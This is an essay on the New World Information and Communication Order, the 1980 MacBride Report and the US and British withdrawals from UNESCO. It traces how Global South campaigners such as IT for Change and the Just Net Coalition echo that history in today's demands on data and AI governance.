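# The New World Information and Communication Order and the MacBride Report as a precedent for Global South demands in AI governance

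## What the Non-Aligned countries demanded and what the MacBride Report recommended

The New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO) was a programme of the 1970s and 1980s in which governments, mostly of former colonies, asked for a more balanced global system of news, media and communication technology. They complained that a few organisations in a few rich countries controlled most of the news and media that crossed borders. Campaigners with a similar complaint about data and AI now cite NWICO as a precedent. Cong (2022) argues in *Contesting Freedom of Information* that the old dispute still helps explain how flows of digital data reproduce inequalities between countries.

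The NWICO programme came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that joined neither the American nor the Soviet bloc in the Cold War. Seventy-five of them, a majority of the UN's membership, attended the movement's 1973 summit in Algiers. Their larger project was the New International Economic Order (NIEO), a set of demands for fairer rules on trade, finance and technology. The UN General Assembly proclaimed the NIEO on 1 May 1974, and member states promised in the declaration that it would "correct inequalities and redress existing injustices". NWICO was its counterpart in communication. In *The New International Economic Order*, a study for UNESCO, Pavlic and Hamelink (1985) thought it more accurate to treat the two as aspects of one order, since banking, trade and industry already depended on telecommunications and computers.

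UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, became the main forum because its mandate includes promoting "the free flow of ideas" through mass communication. By the 1970s the free flow of information was a doctrine that news and media should cross borders without hindrance from states. The United States was its firmest defender, and sometimes its only one, citing Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1972 the General Assembly voted 102 to 1 to draw up principles on television broadcast directly from satellites, with the United States casting the only vote against. Pavlic and Hamelink quote a US government agency that attributed the result to many states' fear of what the Americans would do with their technological lead.

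NWICO's advocates mostly wanted to qualify the doctrine of free flow, not abolish it. The freedom to send news is of little use to a country with no news agency, few transmitters and very high cable rates. UNESCO adopted the formula "free and balanced flow", though nobody found a good measure of balance. Bogdan Osolnik, a Yugoslav journalist, explained the formula in terms of the equality of cultures, the pluralism of values and each state's right to protect its sovereignty in culture and information. The appeal to sovereignty was bound to cause trouble, because governments could invoke it against their own newspapers as well as foreign broadcasters.

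### The complaint

Four Western agencies dominated international news: Reuters, Agence France-Presse, and two American agencies, the Associated Press and United Press International. The other large agency was the Soviet Union's TASS. According to Cong, the four Western agencies controlled the flow of news among southern countries as well as between South and North, so an Indian editor might have to depend on London or New York for news of Kenya.

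The means of communication were just as unequal. In a 1962 UN General Assembly resolution, cited in Nordenstreng's (2011) *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*, governments acknowledged that 70 per cent of the world's people lacked adequate information facilities. McPhail's (1981) *Electronic Colonialism* reports that in 1978 developing countries had two thirds of the world's population but less than half of its newspapers, with a daily circulation one sixth of that in the industrialised states. Television depended on imports. *The MacBride Report legacy and media democracy today*, an essay from WACC, a Christian organisation for communication rights, reports that 84 per cent of prime-time programming in Guatemala in 1973 came from abroad, three quarters of it from the United States.

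Telecommunication prices followed colonial routes. A message from New Delhi cost much more to send to Kabul, about a thousand kilometres away, than to London. This is perhaps the best evidence in the dispute because it does not depend on a theory of editorial bias. Even Elie Abel, the American journalism dean who wrote the main reply to the Non-Aligned case, agreed that telecommunication tariffs needed reform.

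The complaint about content is harder to settle. Western editors looked for the unusual, which in poor countries meant coups, famines and earthquakes. A new irrigation scheme or a slow rise in literacy gave correspondents no "event" to report. Narinder Aggarwala, a journalist at the UN Development Programme, wanted what he called "process-oriented news". Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, told the Non-Aligned information ministers in 1976, "We want to hear Africans on events in Africa." The agencies replied that they had good reason to be impartial because they had to satisfy subscribers of all political views. That reply answers the charge of deliberate slant better than the charge of neglect.

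Mustapha Masmoudi, Tunisia's Secretary of State for Information, built these grievances into a legal argument. He argued that news agencies treated information as merchandise and selected what would sell in their main markets, so people in developing countries consumed news designed for others. The law protected this arrangement by treating freedom of information as the freedom of "the informing agent", which gave most of the right to those who already owned the means of communication. Masmoudi concluded that information was "a social good and a cultural product", that the right to it belonged to communities as well as individuals, and that every country should have equal access to its sources and an equal chance to take part. He therefore called for regulation that would include a right for states to have false reports corrected, rules of conduct for journalists, and a new division of radio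 frequencies. By his count, 90 per cent of frequencies served developed countries, where a tenth of humanity lived.

Abel accepted that the imbalances were gross but attributed them to uneven development rather than a will to dominate. Abel pointed out that most developing countries did not let their newspapers and broadcasters subscribe to the foreign agencies; the subscriber was the government or a body it controlled. Abel also noticed that Masmoudi wanted rules to protect journalists from their employers but none to protect them from "the dead hand of government control". Both points have force and weaken the idea that the agencies sent foreign news straight into southern homes, but neither addresses the cable rates or the shortage of newspapers.

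Cees Hamelink, a Dutch communication scholar, focused more on ownership than on culture. He argued that power over the world economy rested on control of finance capital, technology and marketing channels, each of which strengthened the others. Corporations that had expanded across borders after 1945 needed ever larger networks to coordinate their plants, sales and advertising, which tied the growth of communication technology to their interests. Hamelink called this combination the "communications-industrial complex". If a private firm abroad held and processed the data on a country's resources, part of the information its government needed for national decisions was held outside the country. Hamelink therefore saw information as a national resource that, unlike copper or cocoa, its owner could sell many times.

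Some states tried to turn that idea into law. When American satellites began surveying the earth in 1972, Argentina and Brazil led a campaign to extend a state's sovereignty over its minerals and crops to information about them, so that nobody could survey a country from space without its consent. The campaign failed, and the UN principles of 1986 allow a surveyed state to consult the surveying state and see the data, but not to veto the survey.

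Jan Pronk, a Dutch economist and politician, expected progress to be slow because developing countries needed economic power to change the information order but could not gain that power without changing the order. He proposed that they rely more on one another and partly detach themselves from the existing system.

### From Algiers to Nairobi

At Algiers in 1973 the Non-Aligned heads of state called for joint action on mass communication. They wanted to reorganise channels left over from colonial rule, revise the agreements that set press cable rates and obtain collective ownership of communication satellites. UNESCO's General Conference took up the issue in 1974, when member states acknowledged that "a handful of countries" dominated the exchange of ideas and materials.

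In March 1976, delegates from 38 Non-Aligned countries met in Tunis and combined scattered complaints into a demand for a new information order. Their information ministers discussed it in New Delhi in July, and their heads of state endorsed it at Colombo in August, declaring a new order in information "as vital as a new international economic order" and saying that most countries had become "passive recipients of biased, inadequate and distorted information". That autumn Tunisia took the Colombo decisions to UNESCO's General Conference in Nairobi, where delegates were already quarrelling over a draft declaration on the duties of the mass media. Unable to agree, they authorised the Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, to set up a commission to study the whole range of communication problems. Nordenstreng, a Finnish scholar who later helped to negotiate the declaration, regards the commission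 as a manoeuvre to avert a crisis and weaken the Non-Aligned offensive.

The Non-Aligned countries had meanwhile started their own news exchange, the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool, which opened on 20 January 1975 with eleven members. Each agency sent its stories to Tanjug, the Yugoslav agency, which retransmitted them in English, French and Spanish. Agencies in Tunis and Baghdad also redistributed stories. According to Pavlic and Hamelink, the Pool received 3,500 items in its first twelve months, fewer than ten a day, and had 68 participating agencies by the mid-1980s. It helped its members exchange news and train journalists, but it could not make the news independent because many of the agencies belonged to governments.

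Some supporters of the new order saw the danger of state control early. The delegates in Tunis criticised state monopolies of information as well as distortions by the big news agencies. At a seminar in Mexico the same year, Latin American researchers insisted that the new order was not meant to "replace the domination of the transnationals by that of national bureaucracies".

### The commission at work

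M'Bow's commission had sixteen members and began work in December 1977. Its president was Seán MacBride, an Irish barrister and former foreign minister who had helped found Amnesty International and had won both the Nobel and Lenin peace prizes. Masmoudi, Osolnik, Pronk and Abel, who had all played leading parts in the dispute, were also members. The other members were Hubert Beuve-Méry, the founder of *Le Monde*; the novelist Gabriel García Márquez; the Chilean researcher Juan Somavía; Sergei Losev of the Soviet Union; and journalists and officials from Canada, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria and Zaire. The commission had no member from Britain, where Reuters was based.

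The commissioners drew on about a hundred background papers, including Masmoudi's and Abel's. McPhail, who interviewed delegates and UNESCO staff in Paris in 1978, attributes much influence to the secretariat and its Yugoslav head, Asher Deleon, who supported the NIEO and, in McPhail's view, repeatedly outmanoeuvred MacBride. The 1978 interim report alarmed Western governments, mainly because two paragraphs described the growing role of public authorities in communication and listed reasons for it with little sign of concern.

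The final text, *Many Voices, One World*, came out in 1980 and soon became known as the MacBride Report. Its central economic finding was that fifteen transnational corporations, based in the United States, the Netherlands, West Germany, France and Japan, controlled the largest part of international communication. The report described how such firms combined production with distribution and judged, in a passage that WACC reproduces, that the trend "may adversely affect the freedom and democratization of communication". It said some limits on concentration might be in the public interest and suggested codes of conduct for transnational firms. It also pointed out that rich countries defended the free flow of information while using patents and export controls to hold back scientific and industrial knowledge, the information with the greatest economic value.

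### The recommendations

In UNESCO's *Many Voices, One World* (1980), the commission set out 82 recommendations in five groups.

| Group | Numbers | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and self-reliance | 1–21 | National communication policies; strong national news agencies; radio before television; cheaper paper and telecommunications; fairer shares of radio spectrum and satellite orbits |
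| Social consequences and new tasks | 22–38 | Assessment of new technologies; patent reform; preference for non-commercial media; national policies on computing |
| Professional integrity and standards | 39–51 | Training for journalists; codes of ethics from the profession itself; free entry for foreign correspondents; voluntary correction of false reports |
| Democratization of communication | 52–65 | An end to censorship; legal limits on media concentration; further work on a "right to communicate"; a public voice in running the media |
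| International co-operation | 66–82 | Gradual steps towards NWICO, in step with the NIEO; more exchange through the Pool; regional data banks; a possible UNESCO planning centre |

The MacBride Report recommended that states use national law to limit monopoly, hold transnational firms to national development policies and reduce advertisers' influence on editors. It also called for limits on state power, in blunter terms than its later reputation would suggest: "Censorship or arbitrary control of information should be abolished." Correspondents should have access to unofficial as well as official sources, and journalists should write their own codes of ethics without government interference. The commission declined to propose special protection for reporters because some body would then have to decide who counted as one, which would open the way to licensing. Western critics later focused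 their criticism on that issue.

The commission also looked beyond newspapers and radio to computing. It found that a few developed countries and transnational corporations held "virtual monopoly situations" in communication technology, and it proposed reforms of patent law and international agreements in response. It recommended that developing countries adopt national policies on informatics, then the term for computing and data processing, "as a matter of priority". These policies should include a centre to compare technologies, central purchasing, local production of software and cooperation with neighbours. Groups of countries should build regional data banks and choose foreign suppliers so as not to deepen their dependence. Transnational firms should give host governments, on request, the information they needed to make laws and judge the firms' performance, and should explain their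 global structure to the public and trade unions.

The reason for all this was bargaining power. Cong notes that, in the body of the report, the commissioners observed that the unequal spread of data banks deprived developing countries of vital data and weakened them in negotiations with foreign governments and companies. But the commissioners also wrote enthusiastically about electronic networks linking millions of brains "into an enormous collective intelligence". WACC counts fifteen uses of "privacy" in the report and none of "surveillance". In *Rehabilitation of the MacBride Commission*, written 25 years later, Masmoudi singled out the joining of media and informatics as a point on which the commission had anticipated later thinking about the information society. He was assessing work he had taken part in, but the recommendations on software and data banks support his claim.

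The report's recommendations were weakest on funding. The commissioners suggested domestic taxes on advertising and more foreign aid. Only an appendix of proposals that the commission had not approved includes the bolder idea of an international duty on the use of the radio spectrum and satellite orbits and on the profits of transnational equipment makers. Losev objected to the principle of an international tax, while MacBride and the Canadian member, Betty Zimmerman, doubted that anyone had thought it through.

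### Dissent inside the commission

Members recorded their disagreements in signed comments on the recommendations. Abel wrote that the commission had never seen evidence that market considerations necessarily harmed the flow of communication, and called it "a travesty" to talk of curbing monopoly in countries where the media were a state monopoly. Losev objected from the opposite side, writing that censorship was a matter for each country's own legislation and that the paragraph on free access for foreign correspondents was "completely unacceptable". MacBride was also in a minority, because he wanted journalists to have the special status and protection that the commission had refused them.

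García Márquez and Somavía objected to a tendency to "glorify" technical solutions, and wrote that the promise of technology was "neither neutral nor value-free". They thought that money and training alone would not correct the imbalance, and that a "Marshall Plan" for communication in the Third World would tend to reproduce Western values and the interests of transnational firms.

Hamelink made a related criticism in a 1981 collection of essays by scholars who supported NWICO but found the report too timid. He argued that the report's legal measures were too weak to restrain the corporations it described, and that the new order was likely to be "the order of the transnational corporations". Nordenstreng, another contributor, still faults the commission for leaving NWICO undefined. The criticism is fair, since the commissioners' closing pages described the new order as "a stage in a journey",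 which left governments considerable room to decide what it would lead to.

### What governments wanted from it

Several southern governments had asked for more state power than the commission was willing to recommend. In the talks on the mass media declaration, they proposed that states should be internationally responsible for what their media did abroad, and that a state harmed by false reports should have a right to correction. Syria wanted governments to do their utmost to keep even media outside their direct jurisdiction in line with the aims of peace and understanding. Western delegates saw these proposals as a licence for censorship. UNESCO's members dropped state responsibility and the right to correction from the declaration they adopted in 1978, and the MacBride commissioners later preferred voluntary corrections to international rules.

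At the 1978 conference, the United States delegation offered training centres and satellite services for rural areas, partly to draw attention away from standards for the press. This was the "Marshall Plan" that García Márquez and Somavía distrusted. Developing countries still took the offer seriously, and in 1980 UNESCO set up the International Programme for the Development of Communication to channel such help. In 1979, UNESCO's officials told the United Nations that the commission's final report, together with the declaration and the resolutions on the new order, would be the "over-all umbrella" for all UNESCO's communication programmes for several years.

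At the General Conference in Belgrade in late 1980, governments passed their own resolution on the report. They listed eleven elements on which NWICO "could be based", including press freedom, many sources of information, respect for cultural identity and an end to the harmful effects of "certain monopolies, public or private". In a separate clause, they agreed that it "should be based" on the principles of international law in the UN Charter. Nordenstreng reads the eleven elements as largely a concession to the West and the Charter clause as the important part, because it placed the media under international law.

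A second resolution, from Venezuela, went further than any of the 82 recommendations by asking M'Bow to begin studies that might lead to a formal declaration establishing the new order. In committee, 51 states voted for it and 26 abstained; the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and New Zealand voted against. Both superpowers claimed success. Sarah Goddard Power of the US State Department said that UNESCO was turning away from Soviet-inspired approaches to communication, while Yuri Kashlev, of the Soviet commission for UNESCO, announced "a major victory for the socialist and developing countries".

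## Why the United States and Britain left UNESCO and how the programme ended

In 1976, four years before the MacBride Report came out, the United States threatened to leave UNESCO over the draft declaration on the mass media that had divided the Nairobi conference. By the next conference, in Paris in 1978, American diplomats had decided to bargain instead. Nordenstreng negotiated the declaration's wording in private with a British journalist and a Peruvian journalist-diplomat, and UNESCO's members adopted it by consensus after eight years of argument. Western governments had got rid of the clauses they feared most, and southern governments had obtained a promise of technical and economic aid. Three weeks later the UN General Assembly endorsed the result, also by consensus.

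The aid came through the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC). Developing countries had wanted a special fund within UNESCO for their media, but the compromise was closer to the American offer of 1978. IPDC was to finance practical projects, such as communication networks, that avoided awkward questions about what the media should say. Nordenstreng described NWICO as southern diplomats' "political currency to buy infrastructure", but they did not get much infrastructure because IPDC never raised enough money to meet the need.

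### The case against the new order

The truce broke down in 1981, after Ronald Reagan became president. In May, 63 delegates from 21 countries met at Talloires in France for a conference organised by an American university and the World Press Freedom Committee, a lobby for news organisations. Most were owners, managers or leading journalists from private media, and a few came from developing countries such as Egypt, Jamaica and Malaysia. They urged UNESCO to stop trying to regulate the world's news and instead help poorer countries build up their media. The Non-Aligned countries' information council, meeting in Guyana the same month, denounced a "campaign of destabilization" by news agencies and corporations.

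Critics objected that someone would have to decide when a flow of news was "balanced" and would need power over editors to correct it when it was not. In practice only governments had that power, and many of the governments asking for balance already controlled the press at home. Rosemary Righter, a journalist for *The Sunday Times*, argued after the Belgrade conference that the concept implied a larger role for governments, which she expected them to use to mobilise the media for national unity, cultural sovereignty and political goals. If this was right, the liberal intentions of some of the MacBride commissioners hardly mattered, because governments would carry out the programme.

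Licensing was the most alarming example. An authority that gave reporters special protection would probably issue them with cards, which it could also refuse or revoke. If the law then required a card for reporting, officials could silence a journalist without censoring any articles. A code of ethics would be just as dangerous if the penalty for breaking it were losing the card.

Reagan made this objection in a letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives in September 1981, rejecting licences that some UNESCO members had proposed to "protect" journalists. By then the House had resolved, in what became known as the Beard amendment, to withhold the American contribution if UNESCO adopted any policy that had the effect of licensing journalists, censoring news or imposing mandatory codes of practice.

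The MacBride commissioners had refused to recommend special protection for the same reason. International organisations of working journalists, meeting in Baghdad in early 1982, also denied that the new order meant licensing or government censorship. Baghdad was an awkward place to make that denial because the Iraqi state controlled the press. Cong reports that other defenders argued a government could censor the media with or without a national communication policy, and whether the media were publicly or privately owned. That is true, but it does not remove the worry that a UN agency's approval would make censorship easier to defend.

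Nordenstreng also objects to the Talloires declaration's claim that press freedom is a basic human right. International law gives freedom of expression to "everyone", not to newspaper companies, and attaches duties to it. The distinction is fair, but a state that refuses a reporter a licence also takes away an individual right.

On the whole, the critics had good reason to distrust several of the governments behind NWICO, but little reason to blame the commission for licensing. UNESCO never adopted a licensing scheme. Nordenstreng points out that the United States could not have justified its exit under the Beard amendment, because there was no evidence that UNESCO had restricted the flow of information.

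### The American and British withdrawals

George Shultz, the US secretary of state, gave UNESCO notice of withdrawal on 28 December 1983. Under an exit clause that members added to UNESCO's constitution in 1954, a withdrawal takes effect on the last day of the following year. Charges of politicisation were much older than NWICO. UNESCO's director-general listed earlier departures in a report reprinted in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*. Poland left in 1952, complaining that UNESCO had become "a docile instrument of the cold war". South Africa left in 1956 over publications on race, and Portugal left in the early 1970s after resolutions about its colonies.

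In his letter, now in the Reagan Library's declassified folder *France (12/26/1983-01/17/1984)*, Shultz complained of trends in UNESCO's "policy, ideological emphasis, budget and management". The letter contains one passing reference to the free flow of information and none to NWICO or the MacBride Report. Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* reports that assistant secretary of state Gregory Newell publicly accused UNESCO of politicising almost every subject, of hostility to "a free market and a free press", and of "unrestrained budgetary expansion".

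American diplomats in Paris received franker talking points for their meetings with the French government. These did name NWICO, as something that "directly threatens" the free exchange of information and a free press, but it was one complaint in a long list. Others were that UNESCO, alone among UN agencies, had just passed a budget with substantial growth in its programmes, that it gave a comfortable home to pro-Soviet debates, that it promoted collective rights over individual ones, and that it let Soviet propaganda about disarmament into its work on education. The diplomats were also to say that the United States would look for ways to stay in IPDC, "which is important".

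The folder also contains the conditions under which Washington might reconsider. UNESCO would have to curb political diversions, stop suppressing the views of the Western minority, and adopt budget and management procedures that allowed genuine evaluation of its programmes. None of the conditions mentioned news, journalists or the information order. NWICO could have counted as a "political diversion", but a government leaving mainly because of it would surely have asked UNESCO to drop it.

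The complaints about management were more than a pretext. Time reported that M'Bow's personnel director was his wife's cousin, and that M'Bow had reportedly answered American protests about the budget with an accusation of racism. *UNESCO pullout intent is reform*, a news report from December 1984, stated that even UNESCO's own staff accepted the need for reform. Voting was another grievance. Western countries supplied at least 69 per cent of the budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO ponders a future without US; other nations seek reform from within* (1983), but each had only one vote and developing countries were in the majority.

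The United States remained a member during 1984 and pressed for changes. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged it not to relent. In a paper for the foundation, *UNESCO* (1984), Lasater repeated the charges of politicisation and bad management and added that UNESCO consistently favoured "statist" solutions, which gave governments more power. Newell announced on 19 December that circumstances had "not changed sufficiently", and the withdrawal took effect at the end of the month. Shultz left behind an observer mission and promised a panel to follow UNESCO's reforms, which "could lead us, once again, to join".

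UNESCO lost $47 million a year, a quarter of its $187.2 million budget. Britain, which paid a little under 5 per cent, gave notice in late 1984 with similar complaints about politicisation and inefficiency, and left at the end of 1985. Shortly before leaving, it joined the consensus at UNESCO's conference in Sofia on a resolution that allowed study of the new order to continue. "It's not about information. It's about politics, high politics," Peter Blaker, the British minister responsible for UN affairs, had said of the dispute in 1981.

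### How far the report was to blame

The order of events is evidence against the idea that the MacBride Report drove the United States and Britain out of UNESCO. The United States first threatened to leave before the MacBride commission was set up. It then accepted the 1980 resolution on the report, and in 1983 it joined a consensus that described NWICO as "an evolving and continuous process". Western governments had insisted on that phrase because it committed nobody to a fixed set of rules. When the United States left, it was getting much of what it wanted on communication.

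The wider dispute over NWICO was still one of the causes. Newell complained of a threat to the free press, and the talking points included the same complaint. Cong treats the two exits as the culmination of a campaign by American media corporations. Newspapers had a direct interest in the dispute that they would hardly have had in UNESCO's finances. Time reported that even the liberal *New York Times* and *Washington Post* cheered the decision to leave.

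Nordenstreng argues that the main cause was instead a strategic turn away from organisations where a majority of states could outvote the United States. A former Carter administration official called UNESCO "the Grenada of the United Nations", after the small island that American troops invaded in 1983, meaning that it was an easy target that could be made an example to larger ones. American diplomats denied any wider disengagement from the UN in their talking points, but they would have done so whether or not it was true. Nordenstreng took part in the dispute and has reasons to clear NWICO of blame, but the American conditions included a complaint about minority views, which supports his explanation. Most plausibly, resentment of majority voting, budget growth and M'Bow's management all contributed, and NWICO made each easier to present to the American public as a reason to leave.

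### Weaknesses inside the movement

Outside pressure explains only part of the failure. NWICO's advocates relied on the state to build networks, plan communication and discipline foreign companies, but most said little about what that state might do to its own citizens. Cong regards the Western charge of censorship as "hardly genuine" but accepts that it exposed a real problem, which the movement largely neglected.

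A few supporters of the new order also addressed unfree and unequal communication within countries. George Verghese, the Indian member of the MacBride commission, wrote that news needed freedom and balance "at home as much as abroad". Luis Ramiro Beltrán, a Bolivian communication specialist, condemned "vertical" communication, in which foreign or domestic elites talk down to everyone else. He proposed group discussion and small local media instead. The American critic Herbert Schiller warned that privileged people in poor countries might use the anti-colonial cause to restore their own rule over the masses.

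Reliance on the state also put cultural minorities at risk, because a government that promotes a single national culture against foreign influence may impose the majority's culture on everyone else in the country. Masmoudi and others had claimed the right to information for communities as well as individuals, but according to Cong they did not discuss how to identify the community or who would exercise its right, so governments could assume that the right was theirs.

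Supporters disagreed about technology too. Verghese saw "no cause to fear" it and wanted cheap, rugged equipment suited to villages. Schiller replied that technology from advanced capitalist countries served the system of power that had produced it, so adopting it without a democratic choice would bring dependence. Cong finds that most advocates sided with Verghese. They objected to who owned satellites and computers and who profited from them, but seldom asked whether their countries should want the same technology. This made it easier for Western governments to respond to demands for structural change by offering equipment.

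The coalition was fragile. Some Non-Aligned states were at war with each other, including Iran and Iraq. Orthodox communists in Eastern Europe, whose votes the movement needed, suspected that Non-Aligned ideas were eroding their own ideology. The movement also gave something up in each compromise. The Non-Aligned countries had asked for a "new international" order, and critics thought that UNESCO's change to "new world" order weakened the link with the NIEO. Sergei Losev complained that the MacBride Report had "eroded" the position of developing countries. By the mid-1980s, discussion at the UN agencies had moved from who should control information to how to pay for infrastructure.

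### UNESCO's retreat and Windhoek

The Non-Aligned countries could still win votes in the General Assembly, which passed its annual resolution on information in December 1985 by 121 to 19, with the Western countries against. But they could not force the countries that owned most of the media and technology to cooperate, and UNESCO was short of money. In 1987 Federico Mayor succeeded M'Bow as director-general and returned to the older doctrine of free flow. UNESCO pulled out of a planned third round table with the UN on NWICO and let the MacBride Report go out of print. Nordenstreng, who had watched these events closely, describes both NWICO and the report as taboo at UNESCO. He and other supporters continued their work outside governments, founding the MacBride Round Table in Harare in 1989. Soon afterwards the Non-Aligned Movement lost Yugoslavia, one of its central members, and the Cold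 War, which had given the movement its purpose, ended.

In the spring of 1991 the UN and UNESCO brought African journalists together in Windhoek, the capital of newly independent Namibia. The journalists' Windhoek Declaration called for a press free of governmental, political and economic control, and for an end to monopolies of any kind. UNESCO's members endorsed it later that year, and the UN now marks its date, 3 May, as World Press Freedom Day. The journalists kept NWICO's objection to monopoly but no longer relied on the state to correct it. They had experience of state-run media, which made this a stronger criticism of the programme than anything said at Talloires.

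### Later exits and returns

Britain rejoined UNESCO in 1997, after Labour came to power, and the United States followed in 2003. President George W. Bush announced the return in 2002 because, he said, UNESCO had reformed. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) notes that UNESCO did change its management after the American exit in 1984.

Later American quarrels with UNESCO had other causes. In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine, and the United States stopped paying because American law forbids funding UN bodies that do so. At the time it supplied about 22 per cent of the budget, according to NEGlobal's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO* (2025). It lost its vote in 2013. The first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on 12 October 2017, and the country left at the end of 2018. Nauert's official statement, *The United States Withdraws From UNESCO* (2017),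 cited mounting arrears, the need for fundamental reform and "continuing anti-Israel bias". The Biden administration brought the country back in 2023, arguing that its absence had given China more room to shape UNESCO's work, including on AI.

On 22 July 2025 the second Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO again. State Department spokesperson Bruce (2025) said in *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural* that membership was not in the national interest. She accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and the UN's development goals, which she called a "globalist, ideological agenda". She also repeated the American objection to the admission of Palestine. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, denied that the organisation was anti-Israel and pointed to its work on Holocaust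 education. Washington has not rescinded the notice, so American membership ends on 31 December 2026.

US withdrawal threatens UNESCO's finances less now than it did in 1984. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) puts the American share of the budget at 8 per cent, and private contributions have doubled since 2018. According to Cottiero and Haggard, China was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget by 2020.

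## How IT for Change and the Just Net Coalition use this history

IT for Change is an Indian non-profit that works on digital technology and global justice. The Just Net Coalition is a network that campaigns for people and communities to own their data. Both belong to the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition that also includes trade unions, feminist groups and development organisations. The Forum had 15 named members in 2023. By 2025 it had 44 member organisations, with IT for Change as its secretariat, according to a joint statement by the Forum and the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS.

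These groups make much the same complaint as NWICO's supporters did, that a few foreign companies control a resource poorer countries need and that rules favouring its free movement help those companies most. But the Forum named neither NWICO nor the MacBride Report in its main submissions on digital policy and AI. The strongest links to the older movement are a few veteran campaigners and a campaign they ran twenty years ago.

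### The campaign for communication rights

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. UNESCO was interested in convening it, but the job went to the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In WACC's *A Global Vision of Digital Justice* (2024), Clemencia Rodríguez, Seán Ó Siochrú and Parminder Jeet Singh think this mattered because UNESCO was used to political arguments between North and South and the ITU was not.

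In 2001 campaigners formed a coalition called Communication Rights in the Information Society (CRIS) to prepare for the summit. One of them was Sally Burch, a British-Ecuadorian journalist who now heads the Latin American Information Agency. Burch (2024) recalls that the ITU and private companies had planned for the summit to be about removing barriers to investment. She helped coordinate a civil society group that met twice a day during the preparatory conferences to agree on common positions. The campaigners got human rights, universal access and support for free software into the official texts, but governments left out many of their other demands.

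In response, civil society delegates adopted their own declaration on 8 December 2003. They called communication "a fundamental social process" and asked for laws against excessive media concentration and for support for community media. The MacBride commissioners had recommended much the same. Campaigners were now making these demands of governments, which had made them on behalf of their peoples in the 1970s.

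The Forum's members include Burch's agency and Nexus, the Irish research cooperative that Ó Siochrú founded. Ó Siochrú has worked on communication rights for more than 35 years. The Forum therefore has members who know the history of NWICO well, though other members may not share their view of it.

Rodríguez, Ó Siochrú and Singh argue that civil society diluted its aims at WSIS by concentrating on the gap in equipment and skills between rich and poor countries. Delegates then spent their time on how to pay for closing the gap, and the money never came. Something similar had happened between 1978 and 1980, when southern governments asked for a new order and got an underfunded aid programme.

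### Which texts name NWICO

The essay by Rodríguez, Ó Siochrú and Singh contains the clearest reference to NWICO by anyone close to IT for Change. Singh had recently stepped down as an executive director there. But WACC commissioned and published the essay, so it is not a statement by IT for Change or the Just Net Coalition.

The three authors describe four rounds of struggle over communication, from NWICO in the first to AI in the fourth. They praise the MacBride Report as the first comprehensive diagnosis of an unequal system, but criticise its compromises and its "complete disregard for gender issues". Above all, they want to keep its idea of a right to communicate. Freedom of expression protects a speaker from interference. Communication rights, as the authors define them, also include being heard, understood and answered, and belong to groups as well as individuals. Because nobody can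 compel an audience to listen, they ask for institutions that would make a hearing more likely, such as community-owned platforms, media regulation in the public interest and a new UN body for communication rights and digital matters.

Their account of how NWICO ended is too simple. They write that UNESCO endorsed the report and that the United States and Britain "threw a fit" and left. This suggests that the two countries left just to punish UNESCO for one report, but the dispute was also about budgets, voting and management.

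WACC has referred to NWICO more often than the Forum has. The editor of its journal introduced a WACC (2021) issue by recalling both NWICO and MacBride. Stefania Milan, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, went further in *Why digital culture needs a new MacBride Commission*, an article for WACC. Milan found three of the MacBride report's concerns (media concentration, commercialisation and unequal access) in social media. Facebook, for example, offered people in poor countries a free but stripped-down service, and critics in India accused it of confining the poor to a "walled garden". Milan compared platform monopolies to the Western news agencies of the 1970s and called for a new commission to study digital communication and propose remedies, but did not say who would appoint it. If a UN agency took that risk again, it would probably face a deadlock like the one in Nairobi.

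Milan also observed that memories of the commission may have faded among activists, who now speak of digital rights instead of a right to communicate. She thought they had lost an emphasis on independence from the market through this change. This may partly explain why the Forum's documents do not mention the MacBride Report.

Several of those documents do use the language of the 1970s. IT for Change's *Input for Global Digital Compact* (2023) asks the UN to adopt the vision of a "just, equitable and non-discriminatory international economic order", a phrase from the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* uses the phrase "a new international order rooted in development sovereignty" and describes the internet as a "communication commons". The Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)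 quotes a promise by UN members that every state has "full permanent sovereignty" over its wealth and natural resources. That principle was central to the NIEO, but the Forum took the wording from the UN's 2030 development goals. Diplomats have used such phrases for fifty years, so they are weak evidence that the drafters had NWICO in mind.

Other texts, including Singh's best-known essay on data and the Just Net Coalition's manifesto, make a similar argument about dependence without the old vocabulary. So does *AI regulation talk*, a 2026 essay in Bot Populi, an online magazine connected with IT for Change. The essay includes a diagram headed "A brief history of the political economy of AI governance". Its history begins in 2022, with generative AI and the summits that followed.

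### Raw data and rented intelligence

Singh's *Developing Countries in the Emerging Global Digital Order*, an essay from about 2017, began with how a platform takes over a sector. A company such as Uber connects a city's drivers and passengers, so it can record what they all do. It feeds these records into software that coordinates journeys better than any single driver could. This draws in more users, who supply more data, and competitors fall behind. Eventually the platform acts as the sector's "brain". Singh compared the sector to a body whose limbs pay the brain rent for every movement, while each movement gives the brain more information about them.

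Almost all these companies were American, with China as the main exception. Singh therefore saw a global pattern like the old trade in raw materials. Data leaves developing countries free of charge, companies in the United States turn it into "digital intelligence", and developing countries then pay to use it. He admitted that the analogy is imperfect because the companies seldom sell the intelligence itself, but use it to run services that they rent out. Renting arguably makes the dependence worse, since a country that buys a machine can at least keep it.

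Singh gave two reasons why so few people objected. Raw data is worthless to anyone without the means to process it, and most people saw only the benefits of free search and translation, along with some irritating advertisements. The harms would come later, once a few companies controlled transport, farming or health care and governments had to buy back statistics about their own countries.

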